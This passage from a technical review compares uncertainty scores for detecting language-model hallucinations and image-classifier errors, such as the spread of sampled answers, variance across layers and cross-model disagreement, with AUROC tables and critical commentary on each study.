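The weights $p_i$ come from the token probabilities of each answer and sum to one. This variant therefore combines the two kinds of score.

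The claim that RDS avoids saturation is weaker than it looks. With straight-line distances, the sum reaches its ceiling of $N$ in exactly the cases where the trace reaches 1. The version with absolute differences can still vary in those cases, but partly because it depends on how the vectors line up with the coordinate axes, which is irrelevant to uncertainty. Two opposite clusters of five in a plane give 10 if they lie on an axis and 14.1 if they lie at 45 degrees to it. Nguyen, Gupta and Le also prove that RDS is never smaller than the trace, but this compares a sum over ten answers with an average, and a measure with larger values doesn't necessarily rank answers better.

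The experiments are a better argument for the method. They cover Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B. These are AUROCs averaged over the four models:

| Dataset | Average token log-probability | Majority vote | Trace | RDS | Weighted RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.641 | 0.537 | 0.637 | 0.648 | 0.660 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.621 | 0.732 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.759 |
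| Arithmetic | 0.655 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 0.663 | 0.895 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| Mean | 0.645 | 0.756 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.797 |

The trace and both versions of RDS use the same sentence encoder. Majority vote is the share of sampled answers that don't match the most common one.

On average, spread clearly beats token probability, but on the hard science questions RDS is ahead by only 0.007, and with Falcon3 token probability is better (0.725 against 0.675). On word problems, counting votes does as well as the weighted RDS. With straight-line distances, RDS averages 0.782, only 0.006 above the trace, so the choice of distance formula matters far less than the decision to compare sampled answers.

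EigenScore on hidden vectors averaged 0.636 in this study, over the three models for which it was available. Chen and colleagues got much better results, but they used a sampling temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, as well as different models and questions, so the two studies don't establish how good EigenScore is.

### Variance across layers

Sampling ten answers costs ten times as much as writing one. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), use a single answer and treat the model's layers as the sources. For each token $t$, they collect the hidden vectors $h_t^0,\dots,h_t^L$ from all layers and compute three numbers:

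$$v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I), \qquad c_t=1-\left\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^l}{\|h_t^l\|}\right\|, \qquad e_t=H(p_t)$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the vectors across layers, so $v_t$ measures their overall spread. The circular variance $c_t$ measures only how much their directions differ, and $e_t$ is the entropy of the token distribution. A small transformer, trained on answers labeled right or wrong, takes these three numbers for each token in order and predicts whether the answer is wrong.

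Because the method reads every token, it can pick up brief changes that an average over the sentence would hide. In the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", $v_t$ starts high, settles and then jumps at "Portugal".

The labels matter because nobody knows in advance how much change between layers is normal. Srey and colleagues found that an earlier method, which assumed a fixed relation between layer changes and correctness, failed because the relation differs between models. These are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

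| Dataset | Perplexity | Token entropy | Trained probe (SAPLMA) | Variance across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.837 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.786 | 0.775 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.611 | 0.624 | 0.635 | 0.760 |
| MGSM (multilingual maths) | 0.588 | 0.615 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| MATH | 0.692 | 0.712 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.546 | 0.641 |
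| CommonsenseQA | 0.588 | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.683 |

The comparison with perplexity and entropy favors the method, since neither learns from labels. SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on hidden vectors, is a fairer comparison. It scores within 0.004 of the method on SciQ and slightly higher on MATH, but far lower on medicine. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, variance across layers scored only 0.509 on MMLU, which is close to chance.

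Token entropy is one of the three inputs, so these results don't show how well layer variance works alone. Srey and colleagues report that the method transfers to new tasks better than competing methods and doesn't need a large training set. Transfer matters for any trained detector because users rarely have labelled answers for the exact questions they will ask.

### The same wrong answer ten times

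If a model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples, every distance between the answers is zero. RDS and semantic entropy are then zero and EigenScore is near its minimum, so by these measures the answer is about as reliable as possible.

Token probability often fails on the same answers as spread. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.95, ten samples at temperature 1 will all agree 60% of the time, compared with only 3% at a probability of 0.7. Ten identical answers therefore usually mean that the model also gave the answer a high probability. A lower temperature weakens this link. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the only other answer 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of drawing the first to 0.84, and ten samples then agree about 18% of the time. When they do, the token probability of 0.7 still indicates some doubt that spread misses.

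Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classifies wrong answers by which of the two scores can catch them:

| | Answers differ between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Spread | Neither |
| Low token probability | Both | Token probability |

How often both scores fail depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of confident errors persisted across ten samples. The second figure is higher partly because it covers only confident errors.

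*The Alignment Paradox* also tested detectors on answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final token distribution had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, so how a model divides the remaining probability still carries some information. Among very confident answers, a softmax-based score can be more useful than spread.

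Chauhan's results suggest that the problem is worse in better models. On TriviaQA, the best score based on agreement between samples fell from 0.810 for Llama-3-8B to 0.653 for GPT-4o and 0.655 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On unanswerable questions, the best agreement-based and probability-based scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were all between 0.48 and 0.51. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B also did no better than chance on these questions, although an intermediate layer kept a weak signal.

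Rewording the question can expose some of these errors, much as altering an image can. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from those that remain under every rewording. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every rewording, the spread across rewordings does not reveal the error either.

### Asking other models

The 2026 study by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, starts from the repeated wrong answer. It treats the variation within one model as aleatoric uncertainty, and measures epistemic uncertainty by asking other models the same question. If $s$ is the similarity between two answers, $r_k$ are the $n$ answers of the model under test, and $r_j^{(i)}$ are those of model $i$ out of $m$, then

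$$\mathrm{AU}=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j}s(r_k,r_j), \qquad \mathrm{TU}=1-\frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i,k,j}s\big(r_k,r_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{EU}=\mathrm{TU}-\mathrm{AU}.$$

Suppose the model under test always answers "Sydney", three of four other models always answer "Canberra", the fourth always answers "Sydney", and the similarity between the two answers is 0.2. Then AU is 0. The tested model's average similarity to the other models' answers is $(3\times0.2+1)/4=0.4$, so TU and EU are both 0.6. If all four other models always answered "Sydney", all three scores would be 0.

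Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty (TU) as the sum of the other two, but the AU term cancels, so TU is the average distance between one model's answers and those of other models. This is the closest language-model equivalent of spread across separately trained encoders. It avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates because it compares the answers as text.

The study used ten tasks and five models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. To keep the total number of answers equal, TU used two answers from each model, and AU used ten from one. TU had the higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. With Mistral-7B as the model under test, TU averaged 0.72, while the best of the other methods, which included perplexity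 and token entropy, averaged 0.64. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the model hardly varied. In this group, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Measuring disagreement between models therefore catches errors that sampling from one model misses.

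EU is less useful when many answers are correct, as in summarisation, because the models' answers then differ without being wrong. It also can't detect a mistake that all the models share. The gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was small. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but misconceptions that several models learned from similar text would have the same effect.

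### Models that also take sound and pictures

Omnimodal models accept text, images, audio and video together. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, sampled six answers per question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They proposed scores based on the model's written reasoning and included the spread between final answers as a baseline. Their version of RDS is the average straight-line distance from the mean. They compared these scores mainly with vote share, the fraction of samples that agree with the most common answer, rather than token probability, which is unavailable for many closed models.

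| Questions | Gemini, vote share | Gemini, RDS | MiniCPM, vote share | MiniCPM, RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.451 | 0.665 | 0.724 | 0.712 |
| Images and video | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.596 |
| Sound and vision, multiple choice | 0.563 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.498 |
| Sound and vision, open answer | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.500 |
| Mean | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.656 | 0.576 |

Ghinassi and colleagues call the spread baselines "considerably stronger than we anticipated". The surprise comes almost entirely from Gemini's results on audio, where vote share did worse than guessing but RDS did not. With MiniCPM, RDS fell to chance on both types of question that combine sound and vision. The open-answer set has only 250 questions, so its figures are imprecise, but a second spread measure, based on a log-determinant, was also near chance there (0.514).

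To test whether spread adds anything to vote share, Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same vote share. RDS had an AUROC of 0.751 for Gemini on audio, 0.639 for MiniCPM on audio, and slightly below 0.5 for MiniCPM on questions with both sound and vision. Counting votes discards all differences between answers in the same group, and on audio those differences are apparently informative. They may include differences in wording, which semantic entropy is designed to ignore.

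Adding the spread measures to the reasoning-based scores raised Gemini's average AUROC from 0.601 to 0.643, with every set of questions above chance. The combined detector needed labelled examples to learn how to weight its inputs. Because samples can agree more when the answer is wrong, for particular combinations of model and input type, Ghinassi and colleagues advise checking each such score on a small labelled sample of each input type before relying on it.

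## Benchmark comparisons and field recordings

Most experiments on spread use one or two networks and small images. Larger benchmarks can show whether scores computed from representations add information to scores computed from outputs, but they mostly test other representation-based scores, such as the length of a vector or its distance to training data. The Brazilian malware files are still the closest thing to a field test of spread itself.

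### Softmax confidence in 484 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, compared 484 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, mainly by their softmax confidence. They compared only outputs and have since replaced the paper with two from 2023, so it is mostly of historical interest. It showed that the quality of softmax confidence depends heavily on the network. If a user accepts only the most confident predictions and wants 99% of them to be right, only vision transformers let the user accept more than 30% of the pictures. With EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, the accepted predictions never exceeded 95% accuracy, however few the user accepted.

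Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved both calibration and the AUROC for failure detection. This qualifies the result of Pearce and co-authors, who divided the logits by ten and found no change in AUROC. Pearce and co-authors used entropy, at most 100 classes and a different test. Galil and colleagues used the largest of 1,000 outputs, which may give scaling more chances to change how inputs are ranked.

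Galil and colleagues took thousands of unseen classes from ImageNet-21K and sorted them into eleven levels of difficulty for each classifier. The AUROC fell steadily as difficulty increased and was near chance at the hardest level. This is partly a result of how they defined difficulty, because a class counted as hard if the classifier gave its pictures high confidence. But they measured difficulty on one set of pictures and tested on another, so the high confidence must be due to the class rather than a few odd pictures.

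They also ran the network 30 times with dropout and used the entropy of the outputs as a score. This score was consistently worse than softmax confidence at predicting mistakes on familiar pictures, but it was the best one they tried for detecting unseen classes. So two scores can carry different information even when both come from the outputs.

### Vector length and entropy

In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) trained eleven methods on ImageNet and applied them to pictures of birds, cars and products from online shops. One test measured how well each uncertainty score separated these pictures from ImageNet pictures. The entropy of the class probabilities did well, and so did the length of the representation in an encoder trained without labels, with an AUROC of 0.73. That encoder's training rescaled every vector to length one, so it did not reward shorter vectors for unfamiliar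 pictures.

According to Kirchhof and colleagues, both results occur because unfamiliar pictures tend to get short vectors, which also raise the entropy. Pearce and co-authors explained the success of softmax confidence similarly. Although length comes from the representation and entropy from the output, here they measure much the same thing.

The benchmark's main test gave a different ranking. It measures how well a method's uncertainty score predicts whether an unfamiliar picture's nearest neighbour belongs to a different class. The best methods were an encoder that learns a variance for each picture (0.569) and a module that predicts the classifier's loss (0.568). Neither type was among the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Plain entropy was among the best at detection but transferred poorly. So a learned variance seems to add something to entropy, but not much, since a network trained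 on the new classes reached 0.68.

None of the eleven methods measured spread across encoders. The ensemble's ten heads shared one encoder, and Kirchhof and colleagues scored both the ensemble and dropout by their output probabilities.

### Two estimates with nearly the same ranking

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested whether the usual formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. They applied it to the outputs of twelve methods, including dropout and ensembles, all built on a ResNet-50 and trained on ImageNet. For every method, the rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99. The two would be expected to rank pictures differently more often if average entropy measured only ambiguity and mutual information only lack of knowledge. Some correlation is unavoidable, because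 ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and the network therefore learns less about them. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

The softmax may produce part of the rest. Suppose two networks classify a picture into two classes, and their logit gaps are −1 and 1. They give the first class probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the average entropy is 0.58 and the mutual information is 0.11. If the gaps are 4 and 6 instead, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998, and these fall to 0.05 and 0.003. The logit gaps differ by 2 in both cases, but the mutual information is more than 30 times smaller in the second. Spread computed before the softmax wouldn't shrink like this, which is a reason to expect it to add information, but the benchmark didn't include it.

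It did include Mahalanobis distance, which also uses representations. The rank correlation between this distance and the baseline softmax score was only 0.15. A low correlation is weak evidence by itself, but the distance was also the best of 18 scores at detecting corrupted pictures. It was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about a picture, while nearly all the other scores had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. So the representations contain different information from the softmax score.

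Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned the distance on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. It was also the worst score at predicting mistakes on familiar pictures. The density score of Mukhoti and co-authors, which uses a similar idea, came last at detecting corruptions, with an AUROC of 0.675.

Most scores predicted mistakes on familiar pictures with an AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline's. The main exceptions were two methods that lost their advantage once Mucsányi and colleagues required the models to have similar accuracy. If spread behaves like the other scores, it will do little better than the baseline on this test.

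They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10. On nine of thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below 0.5 with the ranking on ImageNet. This weakens the evidence on spread, because the studies by Park and co-authors and by Ardeshir and Azizan relied heavily on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Stacking several scores

If different scores suit different tasks, a user could keep several. Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, start from an example in which softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance each do well on only one of two tasks, failure detection and out-of-distribution detection. They stack the scores into a vector. The difficulty is that vectors have no natural order: it isn't obvious whether scores of (0.2, 0.9) mean more or less uncertainty than (0.6, 0.5). Their method makes an order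 in three steps:

1. Compute the vector of scores for a set of familiar inputs, which need no labels.
2. Use optimal transport, a way of moving one cloud of points onto another at the lowest total cost, to match these vectors to a simple reference cloud that starts at zero.
3. Map the vector of any new input in the same way, and take its distance from zero as the uncertainty.

Artificial points are added well outside the familiar range because the map would otherwise pull extreme vectors back towards the middle of the cloud.

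In the main picture experiments, they stacked Mahalanobis distance with three scores from the outputs of four-network ensembles. Those three are estimates of total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Stacked | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; street numbers | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.535 |
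| TinyImageNet; ImageNet-R | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.405 |
| Out-of-distribution detection, mean of nine pairs | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.661 |
| Failure detection, mean of three datasets | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.639 |

Stacking protects against a bad component. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing, but the stacked score was hardly affected. Always using the total uncertainty would have worked as well as stacking, though, scoring 0.002 lower on one task and 0.002 higher on the other. These experiments therefore don't show that the representations added much to the outputs. Li and colleagues got a similar result when they added Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence. The sum helped some networks on pictures of textures, but had no clear advantage on two other unfamiliar datasets.

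There is also reason to doubt the table's labels. In seven of the nine pairs, the "aleatoric" estimate detected unfamiliar pictures better than the "epistemic" one, but the reverse should happen if the labels are accurate.

### Explanations of voltage recordings

In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) work with a network that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in the electricity supply, such as sags (short drops in voltage). They compare explanations rather than representations, where an explanation is a map of which parts of a recording matter to the prediction. To make one, they blank out a one-cycle stretch, record how far the probability of the class falls, and repeat this along the whole recording.

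To get several maps for one recording, they draw 100 sets of weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The Laplace approximation sets the distribution's width from the training data, so weights that the data constrain more tightly vary less. Each draw produces a prediction and a map, and the 100 maps together take 7,400 passes through the network.

Draws can agree in their predictions but differ in their maps. Three draws all correctly classified a recording with both flicker and a sag, with comparable entropy, but their maps highlighted different parts of it. For example, two draws could both give the right class a probability of 0.99, but blanking out the sag could lower this to 0.30 in one and 0.95 in the other. The draws would then agree on the original recording, but their maps would differ by 0.65 at the sag.

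Chen and colleagues report that the maps vary more when they add measurement noise, and when they train a network on synthetic waveforms and test it on sags recorded in the field. They say this variation complements predictive uncertainty. The rise alone doesn't establish that, because predictive uncertainty could also rise on the same recordings. The draws that agree on the class but differ in their maps are better evidence. Chen and colleagues present the variation as descriptive information about reliability, which is a weaker claim than saying it predicts mistakes. The field recordings also cover only sags, one of the 15 kinds of disturbance.

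It is doubtful how far this applies to representation spread, because each entry in a map is the difference between two softmax outputs. Variation between maps is therefore disagreement between outputs on altered copies of a recording.

### The objection that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores, or combinations of them, can't fix out-of-distribution detection, because training doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on images of dogs. The representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

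A linear classifier trained on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures gives an estimate of how much of the problem no score could solve, though a real user couldn't train one in advance. With ImageNet as the familiar data and the similar-looking ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 encoder. (A non-linear classifier might do better, so this isn't a strict limit.) Distance is also a less accurate measure when it includes directions in the representation space that are irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the directions that best exposed one unfamiliar dataset raised its AUROC by over 0.10 on average, but made detection worse on other datasets.

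A model's outputs can also be uncertain for familiar pictures, such as the many ImageNet pictures that contain objects from several classes. Scores based on the logits separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that epistemic uncertainty can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. As the training data grow without limit, only one setting of the weights remains plausible. All plausible networks then agree on every input, so epistemic uncertainty is zero even for pictures of unfamiliar things. They also trained a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation for its weights. With more training data, detection of unfamiliar images became worse and approached that of a single network.

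The thought experiment shows that the two quantities are different, but it is less clear that more data must make detection worse. If mutual information shrinks by the same factor for all inputs, its AUROC stays the same. Detection can get worse if the score combines mutual information with ambiguity. Suppose an ambiguous familiar picture has an average entropy of 0.50 and a mutual information of 0.02, and an unfamiliar picture has 0.20 and 0.40. The totals are 0.52 and 0.60, so the unfamiliar picture correctly scores higher. If more data divide both mutual informations by four, the totals become 0.505 and 0.30, and the familiar picture scores higher, although mutual information alone would still rank the pictures correctly. Li and colleagues' experiment appears to use such a combined score, the softmax confidence of the averaged output.

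The argument also assumes that enough data would determine the weights, which is reasonable for a single final layer. In a deep network, different weights may fit the familiar data equally well and still give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Kotelevskii and colleagues point out that networks don't reliably disagree on unfamiliar inputs by default, but that training can encourage them to.

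### What the objection means for each score

How well softmax confidence serves depends largely on what the user wants to detect. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that many users would rather have a classifier label a noisy picture correctly than flag it. To catch mistakes among known classes, doubt about the label is the right thing to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues found that as ImageNet pictures became more corrupted, accuracy fell below 25% while the AUROC for predicting mistakes stayed almost constant. The objection is stronger for unseen classes. Softmax confidence still often detects them, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 in the results Pearce and co-authors collected, but an average can hide complete failures. Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures.

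They suggest that the most natural remedy is an extra class for "anything else", but training it requires suitable examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice. The detectors that Nguyen and co-authors trained on spread also needed unfamiliar examples, so they may have the same weakness.

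Li and colleagues' main experiments don't cover spread, and the argument about growing data applies to only some versions of it. Laplace draws come closer together as the training data grow. Dropout passes don't have to, because the user fixes the share of units to switch off, and the same is true of altered copies and of weight noise with a fixed strength. Separately trained encoders can keep different coordinates however much data they receive, though the difference may be only a rotation. Spread from these sources can therefore remain even with unlimited data, but what remains isn't epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, since more data wouldn't remove it.

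The problem in the dog example is harder to avoid. If an encoder represents dogs as cats, it will probably represent cropped dogs as cropped cats, and the spread will be similar for both. Ten encoders trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks would share this problem. An encoder trained on other data might not, and a dog's nearest neighbours in its space could then differ from those in the classifier's space. Li and colleagues' limit for a single representation wouldn't apply to a comparison between the two spaces.
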